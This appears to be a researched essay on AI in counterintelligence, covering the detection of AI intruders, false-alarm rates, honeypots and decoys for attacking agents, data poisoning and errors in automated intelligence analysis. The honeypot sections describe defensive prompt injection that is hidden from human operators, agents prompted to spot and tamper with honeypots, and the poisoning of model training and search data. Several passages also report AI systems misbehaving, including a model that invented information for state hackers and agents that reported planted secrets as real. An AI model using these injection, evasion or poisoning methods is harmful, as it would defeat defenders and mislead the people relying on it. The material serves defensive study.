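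The researchers identified the harness by how it behaves. Some harnesses hide passwords from the model by replacing them with a masked version. If the intruder tries to log in with the masked version, the defender knows what kind of harness it is using. The method named the right model out of 15 about 90 percent of the time, and the right harness out of four 92 percent of the time. When the researchers told models to give false names, the names became useless for identification, but the models' writing still helped to identify them.

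Identifying the intruder's model is useful for linking several attacks, but less useful for identifying the spy, because many people use the same models. The 90 percent figure assumes that the intruder's model is one of the 15 candidates, and an intelligence service could avoid the list by training its own model.

Automatic responses are easier to justify on networks than elsewhere. *Autonomous Threat Hunting* (Sindiramutty, 2024), a general review, describes software that ranks incidents and starts the response with little manual work. Such software can close a suspicious connection within seconds, and an innocent user usually just logs in again. But false alarms still do harm, because defenders who tire of them write exceptions that make the software ignore certain events. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found that these exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules,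 and an intruder who learns of one can use it to avoid detection.

### Why most alarms are false

Kanellopoulos (2024) writes in *Counterintelligence, Artificial Intelligence and National Security* that AI spots anomalies and predicts threats with "an accuracy that surpasses human capacity". But accuracy is a bad measure of a system for catching spies. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested language models on 381 ordinary computer logs and four that contained insider threats. A program that labeled every log harmless would have been 99 percent accurate but missed all four threats.

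A detector is better judged by the share of its alarms that are right. Suppose 10 of an agency's 100,000 staff are spies, and its detector flags 90 percent of spies and 1 percent of innocent people. It would flag 9 spies and about 1,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms would be right.

Let p be the share of staff who are spies, d the share of spies that the detector catches, and f the share of innocent people it flags. The share of alarms that are correct is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)). In the example p is 0.0001, so even a small f produces far more false alarms than correct ones. Catching the tenth spy would barely change the share of correct alarms, but cutting f to 0.1 percent would raise it to about 8 percent.

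| Detector | Spies flagged | Innocent staff flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, 1% false positives | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| One signal, 0.1% false positives | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Two independent signals, 1% each | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| Three independent signals, 1% each | 7 | 0.1 | 99% |

The lower rows show what happens if the agency acts only when separate detectors, each catching 90 percent of spies, all flag the same person. The agency misses one or two more spies but avoids nearly all the false alarms.

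Real signals are rarely independent, though. An employee with a new baby may log in at three in the morning, enter the building at odd hours and download files to work on at home, so one innocent cause could set off three detectors. If the second detector also flagged a fifth of the innocent people flagged by the first, 200 innocent people would still be flagged, and only 4 percent of alarms would be right. A travel record and a computer log are therefore a better pair than two measurements from the same computer.

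Combining evidence can still greatly reduce false alarms. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) tested detectors on the CERT records, a standard artificial dataset that the paper describes as real. A basic version of its system produced about 80 false alarms a day, and the full version about six. Another method produced fewer than one every two days but found almost none of the culprits.

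The number of false alarms also depends on how often the system checks. The detector in the example produces 1,000 false alarms a year if it runs once a year, but 1,000 a day if it runs daily with the same error rate. A vendor's false-positive rate therefore means little unless the vendor says whether it is per person, per day or per event.

A detector's alerts are much more likely to be right when it looks for something common. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors AI agents inside a company. Of the alerts that reached human reviewers, 34 percent were right, 17 percent were technically right but harmless, and 49 percent were false. The correct alerts mostly concerned exposed passwords and similar credentials. These are far more common than spies, so an agency should not expect a third of its espionage alerts to be right.

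All this makes automatic punishment hard to defend. In the first example, an agency that suspended access after every alarm would lock out about 1,000 innocent employees to stop 9 spies. That could still be justified if the secret is valuable enough, but leaving one spy in place until someone reviews the alarm would have to do more than about 110 times as much harm as wrongly suspending one innocent person for the same period. This could be true of the people who handle nuclear launch codes, but it is unlikely to be true of everybody with a clearance. For most staff, an alarm could trigger a step that is easy and reversible, such as checking an independent source, and a person could then decide whether to suspend access.

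*When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models how much evidence from decoy systems an employer should require before flagging an insider. Requiring more evidence reduces false accusations if nothing else changes. But this advantage can disappear once the employer adjusts the number of decoys and the length of monitoring to catch spies at the same rate as before. The best requirement depends on how the employer weighs the harm a spy does against the harm of accusing an innocent person.

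### AI companies as defenders

When a state's hackers use a commercial model, the company that runs it can do some of the work of a counterintelligence service. It can examine customers' requests and the model's answers, how fast the requests arrive, and whether several accounts act together. It can score this activity for signs of an attack, pass suspicious cases to investigators and ban the accounts, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. But a ban alerts the hackers, so the company, like a counterintelligence service, must choose between blocking them and letting them continue so it can exploit their activity.

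A company can see the conversation but often can't tell whether the target is real, whether its owner consented or whether a stolen password worked. The network defender in Pasquini and colleagues' work sees what reaches the target but not the conversation that produced it. Each could check the other's suspicions, and because they use different evidence, their alarms are closer to independent than two alarms from the same network would be.

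A user's purpose is the hardest thing to judge from a conversation alone. GTG-1002's operators posed as security testers, and genuine testers make similar requests. In the *ADR* deployment, genuine testers caused most of the technically correct but harmless alerts, even though they worked for the company doing the monitoring. An AI company has to distinguish testers from attackers among customers it doesn't know. If it had ten million customers and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, it would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them.

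Identifying who is behind an account is also difficult. An account comes with an internet address and payment details, but a competent intelligence service can disguise both. It can also divide an operation among several companies so that none of them sees enough to raise an alarm.

This monitoring doesn't cover open-weight models on private machines, and running one doesn't take a state's resources. Mulligan expects that even a lone source who wants to invent reports for a case officer could install a model at home, because typing the request into an online service would be too risky in a heavily surveilled country.

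## How collectors and defenders deceive each other

A defender that finds a collector can shut it out, or leave it connected and feed it false information. In Vinci's 2020 scenario, one state's AI system tries to judge whether a rival is preparing for war, and the rival's system feeds it false data. The first system detects the deception and hides that it has. No published case shows machines doing all of this, but researchers have tested several parts of it, mostly on computer networks.

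### Vinci's scenario, move by move

Suppose the minister's service has a system that estimates how likely the neighbouring country is to invade. It updates the estimate every hour from satellite pictures, intercepted radio traffic and railway timetables. Because real invasions are rare, its designers have to build its model of war preparations from old wars and exercises. A person can still check nearly everything at this point. An analyst who doubts the estimate can open the picture of the railway station and count the wagons.

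The neighbour wants to change the estimate. If it plans to attack, it wants the estimate low, and if it is weak and frightened, it may want it high. Its system needs secret information about what the minister's system reads and which items change the estimate. It could steal this information, or it could experiment by having forty flatcars parked at a border station and watching whether the minister sends more reconnaissance flights. A physical deception like this involves many people, any of whom may talk, while altering a timetable on a server might involve nobody. But a state that falsifies its own records has to warn its own users, or its soldiers will turn up for trains that don't exist, and the other side could then try to steal the list of false records.

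To detect the deception, the minister's system needs at least one source that the neighbour doesn't control or has forgotten about. For example, the timetable might show troop trains while the intercepts show nobody calling in crews to drive them. The system also has to distinguish lies from mistakes, and timetables with careless errors are much more common than forged ones. An analyst can spot the conflict if the software displays both sources, but not if it blends them into a single figure such as "12 percent".

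Hiding the discovery is the hardest part. The neighbour is watching to see whether the deception worked, so the minister's side has to keep acting as a deceived state would. Its system would have to work out what estimate it would have produced if fooled, base everything the neighbour can see on that estimate, and keep the real one private. The flights would have to continue. A brigade might have to move to the border, which takes money and an order from the minister. If nobody tells her that the threat is false, her own service is deceiving both her and the neighbour.

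The service therefore needs two sets of records, and a supervisor who can see only the public set can't provide real oversight. A machine could keep both sets. But brigades and budgets also have to fit the pretence, and machines don't run those, so the last move probably needs people more than the other moves do.

### Decoys that give orders

A honeypot is a fake system or file set up to attract intruders. Language models act on the text they read, so a honeypot built for an AI agent can contain instructions as well as bait. Defenders who do this are using prompt injection, which is normally an attacker's technique.

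*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) described a system of this kind called Mantis. It runs decoy services, such as a file server that lets anyone log in. When an attacking agent interacts with a decoy, Mantis adds an instruction to the server's reply. The instruction might send the agent into an endless loop of pointless actions, which runs up its operator's bill, or get it to open a connection that lets the defender into the attacker's machine. Mantis was more than 95 percent effective in tests against attacks driven by models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

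Mantis also uses formatting codes to hide the instruction from a human operator who opens the same reply. The operator sees an ordinary login message, then sees the agent start behaving oddly. To notice the instruction, a person nominally on the loop would have to read the raw text that reached the model, which nobody can do at several requests per second.

Researchers at Palisade Research, an American AI safety organisation, used injected instructions to count AI attackers on the open internet. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) modified a standard decoy for remote logins, ran it at ten internet addresses and advertised it under names that suggested sensitive sites, including a government defence project. The decoy's messages asked visitors to do something that required understanding the text. A visitor that complied quickly was probably an AI agent, because an ordinary attack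 program would ignore the request and a human who complied would take several seconds to read and type. AI agents in the researchers' own tests typically answered within 1.7 seconds.

Palisade Research's decoy recorded 8,130,731 attempts and 8 possible AI agents in about three months. By December 2025, the project's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16.6 million interactions and 14 possible agents, 3 of which had passed both the comprehension test and the speed test.

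That is about one possible agent per 1.2 million interactions, but this rate may understate how common AI spies were. A decoy open to everyone mostly attracts programs that attack everyone, and Reworr and Volkov list attackers of specialised or state-level targets as a blind spot. The GTG-1002 campaign, for example, took place in the same period against targets that people had picked. An agent trained to ignore instructions in the material it reads would also fail the comprehension test and look like an ordinary program. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) write that knowledge of how attacking agents behave is "almost entirely lacking", and they want governments to fund research on honeypots for agents.

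Injection also seems to become less effective over time, because AI companies train their models to resist it. Pasquini and colleagues gave it up for this reason in their later work on identifying an attacker's model. They also set aside methods that break into the attacker's machine, since these can count as hacking back.

### Decoys that only lie

Most decoys from 2026 present false facts rather than orders and leave the agent to draw the wrong conclusion, which is much closer to what the neighbour does in Vinci's scenario. Decoys are also becoming easier to build. In *Honeyval* (2026), a language model writes all of the decoy's replies from a description of the application the decoy imitates.

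*AgentSnare* (2026) describes a defence that adds fake files and services during an attack, based on what the attacking agent has done so far. The researchers tested it with four attacking models on 15 known software flaws. The agent did not exploit the real target in any of the 60 combinations. Of 724 valid attempts by agents to report success, 648 relied on evidence from decoys.

The agent can still reach the real target in that design, so the target is safe only while the agent goes for the bait instead. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tests a way around this. Before any attack, two instances of Claude Opus 4.8 study an application's code and plan fake pages, fake passwords and hints that lead to them. The planning typically costs about $2 and takes 7 to 16 minutes. Fixed software then watches each visitor. Once a visitor uses a fake password, opens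 a fake page or attacks a spot that the planners marked as risky, the software sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application that holds a fake secret.

Claude Opus 4.8 broke into the real application on 26 of 40 tasks without the defence and on 5 with it. The researchers had designed the defence on those tasks and against that model, so they also tested it against Artex, the attack tool named in the reports of breaches at US agencies. Artex broke in on 20 of the 40 tasks without the defence and on none with it, though only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 new tasks, the number of Artex break-ins fell from 15 to none.

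The software usually identified Artex within about half a minute, after five or six requests. Many of Artex's attacks still worked, but on the copy, so Artex's operator would have thought the operation had succeeded.

Artex presented a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks. In 20 of those, it had not broken into anything, so the bait alone produced the false finding. Five of its reports labelled one item a decoy but listed another planted item as real. In one of them, Artex recognized that an administrator's password was fake because the login failed, then reported a secret key from the same file. A human analyst who found one forgery in a file would probably distrust the rest of it. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. The two attackers had different instructions and software as well as different models, so it isn't clear what caused the difference in results.

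These results should carry somewhat less weight for espionage. The researchers kept only one run per task. Their software could always link requests from the same visitor, whereas a competent spy changes addresses and would look like a new visitor each time. The study also compared deception only with no defence, so the results don't show whether lying to an intruder works better than refusing its requests.

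*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) compared three versions of a server, using a small model as the attacker in 20 sessions for each. When the server leaked a real key, the model stole the records in all 20 sessions. It never stole them when Ghifiardi removed the leak or replaced the real key with a fake one that triggered an alarm. With the fake key, the server also identified the intruder and cut it off in 19 of the 20 sessions. Ghifiardi concludes that fixing the weakness accounted for all the prevention and that the decoy added detection.

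This is right for his server, which had one flaw that its owner knew about. Once the owner had fixed it, a decoy had nothing left to prevent. The defender in Roh and colleagues' tests did not know where the flaws were, which is the usual situation for a ministry facing a foreign intelligence service. It makes sense to fix the known flaws and use decoys for the others.

Ghifiardi also found a problem specific to AI. Defenders who use honeypots assume that innocent users never touch them. In one of his trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but came across the fake one, used it instead and lost its access. As organisations give more routine work to agents, contact with a decoy will become weaker evidence of spying.

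### When the intruder expects a trap

Most of these experiments used attackers with little or no preparation for deception. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested attackers both with and without such preparation, running three models against eleven network layouts and collecting 1,544 reports. Half of the experiment used an ordinary prompt, and the other half used a prompt that listed the known signs of common honeypots and explained what they meant.

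The ordinary agents correctly identified 19 percent of the honeypots, and the prepared agents identified 97 percent. Both groups had gathered almost the same evidence, but without the explanation the ordinary agents did not treat it as a sign of deception. The prepared agents mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7 percent of the time.

The honeypots were open-source products with well-documented faults. A state's secret design should go unrecognised for longer, though perhaps not much longer. An automated intelligence service that learns to recognise a trap can add a paragraph to a prompt and have it reach every agent within minutes, while a human service has to retrain its officers.

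Cordeiro and colleagues then attacked the honeypots. They disabled one without leaving an entry in its log and changed the information that another displayed to later visitors. This is the nearest public experiment to the end of Vinci's scenario, in which a collector recognises the deception and corrupts the deceiver's information. The researchers planted text identifying the system as a honeypot, whereas a collector that wanted to keep its discovery secret would have planted less conspicuous text.

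A decoy may have some value even if the intruder recognises it, because checking takes effort. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) notes that an agent, unlike a fixed script, can reconsider whether a suspicious machine is worth attacking. People react to suspicion too. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study of 130 professional security testers in which those who had heard that decoys might be present made less progress, even when they couldn't tell which systems were false. A defender might get part of this benefit from a rumour of decoys, without deploying any.

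### Lying to the analyst

All these decoys work only against an intruder. The minister's system may never break into anything, so the neighbour has to put false data where the system will find it. This is called data poisoning, and it can corrupt either the data a system learns from or the data it analyses. If the neighbour adds mislabelled pictures to the system's training data, the system may mistake tank transporters for timber wagons for years. But the neighbour has to guess, long before the crisis, which pictures its rival will collect. It is easier to mislead a trained system with a false timetable, but this affects only the answers that depend on the timetable.

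The neighbour can do this without access to the minister's computers, by publishing false stories online. Language models learn from web pages, and many also search the web when they answer a question, so a hundred websites that repeat the same false story can influence a model even if no person visits them. The method should work best on obscure subjects. A false claim about a railway junction may have no honest pages to compete with, unlike one about a famous politician, which would compete with thousands.

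A state might also flood the channels without trying to make anyone believe a particular claim. Mulligan describes worries about a "fog of war" machine that fills a battlefield with so much false data that surveillance becomes impossible. He also thinks analysts facing an endless supply of plausible material might give up.

Human sources can also give collectors false reports. An agent who has lost his access, or wants more money, has always been able to invent them. Mulligan points out that such an agent can now give a language model the names of his colleagues, the structure of his office and his own past reporting, and get back stories that fit all of it. The stories get better if he adds his case officer's personality and usual questions. People who were never agents can also pose as sources. A foreign official with a plausible title and a need for cash once had to be clever and a good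 storyteller to keep this up, but a model can now do much of that work for him.

Mulligan notes that convincing fake photographs and documents used to require an intelligence service's help, so a first-rate forgery was a clue that the source was a double agent. Now that anyone can make one, an officer can no longer tell from its quality whether he is dealing with a greedy clerk or a hostile service, which call for very different responses.

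Mulligan's remedies also use AI. Drones could check whether a source works where he claims to, and an AI system could hold the first conversation with strangers who walk into an embassy offering secrets. Mulligan cites a model that separated liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, but he expects it to do worse in the field. If a clerk read a language model's fabrications aloud to an AI interviewer, one machine would be deceiving another, much as Vinci imagined. Mulligan says that agents may already be using AI to fabricate information, but he offers no actual case.

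### What a report is worth if it may be a plant

The damage from deception can be calculated. Suppose the minister's analysts put the chance that the neighbour is preparing for war at 5 percent. They then receive a report that fuel is moving to the border. Such a report appears 50 percent of the time if the neighbour is preparing, and 5 percent of the time if it isn't, because of exercises and mistakes.

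The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the report supports the idea of war. It is the probability of seeing the report if the neighbour is preparing, divided by the probability of seeing it if the neighbour is not:

likelihood ratio = 0.50 / 0.05 = 10

To use the ratio, an analyst states the starting chance as odds and multiplies the odds by the ratio. A 5 percent chance is odds of 1 to 19. A ratio of 10 changes those odds to 10 to 19, which is a chance of 10 in 29, or about 34 percent. A report with a ratio of 1 would change nothing, however alarming it sounded, because it would be equally likely whether the hypothesis was true or false.

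Now suppose that when the neighbour is not preparing for war, it plants this report 30 percent of the time. It may want to look stronger than it is, or to teach the minister to ignore such reports. In the other 70 percent of cases, the report still appears by mistake 5 percent of the time, so its total probability when the neighbour is not preparing for war is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 33.5 percent. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.5, and the report now raises the chance of war preparation from 5 percent to about 7 percent.

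The analysts can't see whether the neighbour plants reports. They can only suspect it, and the suspicion has its own effect.

| How likely the analysts think it is that the neighbour plants reports | Likelihood ratio | Chance of war preparation after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 34% |
| 10% | 6.4 | 25% |
| 50% | 2.6 | 12% |
| 100% | 1.5 | 7% |

The table applies to true reports as well as false ones. If the minister calls up her reserves when the chance reaches 20 percent, a true report will lead her to do so if her analysts are mildly suspicious. It will not if they think planting is as likely as not, because they will then put the chance at 12 percent, which is correct given what they know. A neighbour that really is preparing for war can therefore gain from a reputation for planting reports, even if it has never planted one.

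Mulligan similarly argues that listeners should change their minds less in response to a message built to persuade, because they can't tell how much of its force comes from the truth and how much from the speaker's skill.

An aggressor is more likely to hide real preparations than to plant false ones. If it hides them well enough that the report appears only 10 percent of the time when war is coming, a report is only twice as likely when war is coming as when it is not. A report then raises the chance of war from 5 percent to just under 10 percent. The absence of a report also becomes less informative, because it lowers the chance only to 4.7 percent, compared with 2.7 percent without the hiding.

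One independent source restores much of the lost confidence. Suppose the analysts are certain that the neighbour plants reports, and have lowered their estimate to 7 percent. A human source in the transport ministry, whom the neighbour doesn't know about, then confirms the fuel movements, and his report has a likelihood ratio of 10. The estimate rises to about 44 percent. If the neighbour has found and turned him, however, he is repeating the same lie, and counting it twice would be a serious mistake.

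### Whether the loop closes without people

Vinci's phrase about machines spying on machines suggests a closed loop, in which each side's system reacts only to the other's output. Researchers have already run short stretches of such a loop in the laboratory. In Roh and colleagues' tests, models planned the deception, fixed software carried it out, and an attacking agent reported the false secret, without anyone approving the individual steps. But people had chosen the target, and in a real operation someone would presumably have read the report and tried to use it.

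Human tasking makes a collection system harder to deceive. An opponent can prepare lies for the questions it expects, and a system that generates all its own questions is easier to predict than one that also answers questions from politicians. A minister worried about an invasion by a neighbouring country may ask about that this week and about grain prices the next, which the neighbour's deception doesn't cover. However, agents already choose most of their own intermediate steps, so the human contribution could shrink to one question a month.

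Outside sources matter more, because the neighbour has to fake physical things as well as data. An invasion needs fuel, ammunition and hospital beds near the border. A system can forge the records of these in a second, but it can't forge the beds, and anyone who visits the hospital can count them. The two sides' systems form a closed loop only if the minister's service stops looking at things that the neighbour's software can't alter. This could happen without anyone deciding on it, because drivers and informants are slow and expensive, and digital sources look like better value in every year before the war.

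Slow channels also help. A dead drop may take a week, but Mulligan argues that a properly executed one gives the officer confidence that the message came from his agent, even if the agent is lying or wrong. Embassies and old-fashioned meetings between officials have a similar advantage. None of these channels helps much when a decision has to be made in minutes. A closed loop is most plausible and most dangerous in those cases, where automated alerts on each side may also reinforce each other.

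In the network experiments, deception clearly favours the defender. The defender controls the network and can plan its deceptions for a couple of dollars, while the intruder has to judge every file correctly. The advantage shrinks when the intruder knows the signs of a trap, and it depends on the intruder having no other way to check what it finds.

But the "defender" in counterintelligence is only whoever has the secret. In Vinci's scenario, the defender may be about to start a war, and the state under threat is doing the spying. If AI makes it easier to mislead a spy than to inform one, some of the benefit will go to states hiding an attack, and peaceful states will find it harder to show their neighbours that they are not preparing one.

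## How errors pass from automated analysis into a warning

An intelligence service can mislead its own government even when no opponent has deceived it. In *ai and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal, a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin describes intelligence as delegation. A minister can't sit in on a foreign cabinet meeting, so she has a service watch and interpret events for her. Services now delegate some of this work to software, and one automated step can build on a mistake made in the step before it.

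### What American agencies have automated

On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written with no human involvement. The press accounts leave out the report's subject and whether anyone checked it before it reached a reader, so it could have been a warning of war or a summary of foreign newspapers.

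Ellis also announced AI "coworkers", which the CIA plans to build into all its analysis platforms within about two years. They will sort incoming material, point out trends, compare drafts with the agency's professional standards, and help write key judgments, the short conclusions at the front of an assessment. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

He said the coworkers would not do the analysts' thinking, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports his assurance that people will keep making the important decisions. People may still make the final decision, but a busy minister may read only the key judgments, and an analyst who starts from a machine's draft is likely to spend more time improving its conclusion than looking for a different one.

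All 18 US intelligence organisations use Osiris, a CIA system that summarises publicly available material, according to the trade publication ExecutiveBiz. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) wants AI to sift tens of millions of items and a second automated process to distribute the resulting reports.

In June 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, argued that the agency had to move fast because no approach to new technology is risk-free (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). He plans to experiment and correct mistakes along the way. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, similarly argues that American intelligence could become obsolete before it notices unless it changes.

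Ratcliffe's approach suits translation, where a linguist can check a sample the same day, much better than it suits warnings of war. If one system puts the chance of invasion at 1 percent every day and another puts it at 5 percent, both will seem to work through ten years of peace, and the agency would see no error to correct until war came.

### From a phone call to the minister

Suppose the minister's service intercepts a call in which a railway clerk says his cousin heard that fuel is going to the border. Nobody is trying to deceive anyone, but the word the clerk uses for the reason can mean either "exercise" or "operation" in the neighbour's language.

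The first system selects which calls an analyst will see. If it discards this one, nobody may ever discover the mistake, because analysts can't ask about a call they don't know exists. The system can also mislead analysts with the calls it keeps. If the service intercepts 1,000 calls a day about the railways and 5 percent of them sound alarming by chance, a system told to look for signs of war will deliver 50 alarming calls every day in peacetime. An analyst who doesn't know about the other 950 would have good reason to fear war.

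The next system translates the ambiguous word as "operation". A third summarises the call but leaves out the cousin, so a railway official now appears to be reporting the fuel first-hand. Because fuel is a strong sign of war, a fourth ranks the summary as the day's top item, well above a note that the neighbour's army has sent conscripts home for the harvest. The last system labels the summary "high confidence".

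A statement of confidence in an automated analysis might mean that several documents agree, or only that the model produced a confident-sounding sentence. It becomes useful if someone has compared the system's past statements with what happened. Statisticians call a system well calibrated if about 80 percent of the things it rates as 80 percent likely turn out to be true.

Small error rates add up along such a chain. If each of the five steps handles a report correctly 95 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, only 77 percent of reports get through without an error. An agency that tested each component separately might be satisfied with all five and still mislead the minister with nearly a quarter of its reports.

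People make these mistakes too. In May 1984, US analysts assessed whether Soviet leaders really feared an American attack or were only pretending to. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, criticised their assessment. The analysts wrote that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. Deep in the same document, but not in its conclusions, they conceded that the fear might be real and that they knew too little about the Soviet leadership's current thinking.

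Graves (2026) argues in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* that the particular danger of AI arises before the analyst starts work. An AI agent may already have selected, ranked and framed the evidence in a clean, plausible brief. An analyst can often ask the author of a bad human summary what was left out, but this brief has no such author. Claude invented information for the operators of GTG-1002, but an agent can give an analyst a distorted picture without inventing anything.

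### Counting one report three times

Reusing the same information does the most damage to a warning. Suppose the summary of the clerk's call goes into a database, and another system uses it to write the morning brief. An allied service receives the brief, repeats the information about fuel in its own assessment and sends that back. The minister's analysts now have three documents about fuel at the border that are worded differently and appear to come from different sources, although all three are based on the same call.

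In the earlier example, a report with a likelihood ratio of 10 raised the chance of war preparation from 5 percent to about 34 percent. Software that treats the three documents as independent will multiply the odds by 10 three times:

(1 / 19) × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1000 / 19

Counting the call three times gives a chance of war of about 98 percent, and counting it twice gives 84 percent. The correct estimate stays at 34 percent, because the brief and the allied assessment follow from the summary whether or not war is coming. Each copy therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the estimate.

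A service can prevent this by tracking provenance, or where each piece of information came from. It gives every original item, such as a call or a photograph, a permanent number. Every translation, summary and brief lists the numbers of all the items that went into it. Before combining documents, the software uses these numbers to count each original once, so the three documents here, which all come from one call, count as one source.

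Numbering reports by origin only works if everyone keeps the numbers attached, but allies often hide their sources, even from each other. They could exchange coded numbers that show only whether two reports share an origin. Until they do, a service should assume that an unnumbered report may be a copy.

Items from separate sources can also contain the same mistake if the same software processed them. If one translation system gets the same word wrong in three unrelated calls, the provenance record will list three independent sources for a single error. The service therefore has to record which software processed each item as well as where the item came from.

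Even three honest and independent witnesses may justify less confidence than the simple multiplication suggests. In the example, reports of fuel appear 5 percent of the time when the neighbour is not preparing for war. Suppose half of these come from exercises in which fuel really moves. If the analysts become certain that fuel has moved, the likelihood ratio is 0.50 / 0.025, or 20, and the chance of war preparation is about 51 percent. A hundred more witnesses to the same fuel can't raise that chance, because the remaining doubt is about what the fuel is for. The analysts need a different kind of evidence, such as extra hospital beds near the border.

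Graves gives another reason to keep such records. If officials discover that an AI system has been distorting analysis for six months, they will need to know which judgments to reopen. Repairing the model will not undo decisions already based on those judgments, such as a minister's order to move a brigade.

### Operation RYAN

The Soviet Union's warning programme of the early 1980s had several of these faults. Its name, RYAN or VRYAN, came from the Russian for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The fullest official American account is a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, released in 2015 with many passages blacked out. The board drew partly on Oleg Gordievsky, who had been second in command of the KGB's London station before he defected to Britain.

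The system centred on a computer model that the KGB started using in 1979. It held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The model set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it, and the KGB reportedly sent the results each month to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership.

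| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual score by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would warn that they could not guarantee the country's security |

The board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers and because it put a scientific-looking number on something confusing.

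The score may have been roughly right. The board thought an accurate model would have shown the Soviet Union as highly vulnerable. Similar American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the warheads they needed. The KGB's inference from the score was weaker. Its analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. But Soviet economic decline would have lowered the score whether or not anyone in Washington was planning a war, so a low score was almost no evidence of American intentions.

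The other half of RYAN was a worldwide search for signs of an attack. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. He gave his staff until November to prepare the first questions for officers abroad. Some of those officers thought the deadline led to bad questions. The KGB wanted NATO's plans for mobilisation and nuclear strikes, as any intelligence service would, but also information about the American president's flying headquarters, the flow of gold on Wall Street, and the movement of expensive jewellery and rare paintings. It later had its London officers watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses.

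From February 1983, Moscow demanded a report every two weeks, even if there was nothing new. This was a sound idea, because an absence of warning signs is also evidence, and a service that asks only for alarming news won't receive that evidence. But the London station often failed to send the routine reports, and sent alarming ones to satisfy headquarters. None of its political officers working on RYAN believed an attack was imminent. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken, and thought the station's own reporting might be partly to blame.

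One of Moscow's indicators was a campaign for blood donors. The KGB's London station reported a story about a local campaign, and in March 1984 headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. That same month, the station sent a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". KGB field reports customarily left out specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could easily have mistaken the newspaper story for secret intelligence. The board described a cycle in which the leaders' fears produced more reports and the reports increased the fears.

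RYAN was only partly automated. A computer calculated the score, but people wrote the questions, gathered the answers and typed in the data. The board found no link between the model and any military plan, and it could not establish how much the score influenced the Politburo. People also produced the worst of the reporting. An automated collector with the same list of indicators would have found far more blood drives than the London station did, and it probably would not have reported to a superior that the exercise was misguided.

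### The dispute over 1983

Historians disagree about whether Soviet fears nearly led to war. The argument centres on Able Archer 83, an exercise from 7 to 11 November 1983 in which NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons.

According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the Soviet Union responded on an unprecedented scale. It flew more than 36 intelligence missions, put air units in East Germany and Poland on alert, and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would deliver them. The board had little doubt that Soviet officials were genuinely worried, but found it hard to gauge how worried they were. It concluded that the United States might have inadvertently placed relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), a research organisation that spent 12 years getting the board's review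 released, presented it as evidence that the war scare was real.

The historian Simon Miles rejects much of this. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he argues that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" during Able Archer and that Warsaw Pact observers were calm about the exercise.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile on RYAN than on the danger of war. The computer could have been producing scores since 1979 while the worldwide search was still in poor shape, and the board's best examples of bad reporting date from 1984, after the exercise. The absence of any large-scale Warsaw Pact mobilisation supports Miles, but the reported movement of nuclear weapons is harder to explain if everyone was calm. The evidence that RYAN produced bad warnings is much stronger than the evidence that those warnings nearly caused a war.

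### Evidence that doesn't fit

Analysis can also hide a threat, rather than exaggerate one as RYAN did. Before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973, Israel had reports of their preparations. According to Graves, Israeli intelligence discounted the reports because it assumed that Egypt would wait until it could win control of the air and that Syria would not go to war alone. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, considered this assumption, known as the "conceptzia", central to it.

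An assumption like this can make war seem so unlikely at the start that even good evidence changes the estimate little. If analysts begin with a 0.1 percent chance of war, a report with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises it only to about 1 percent. More evidence can still overcome the low starting estimate, since three independent signs of that strength would together raise it to about 50 percent.

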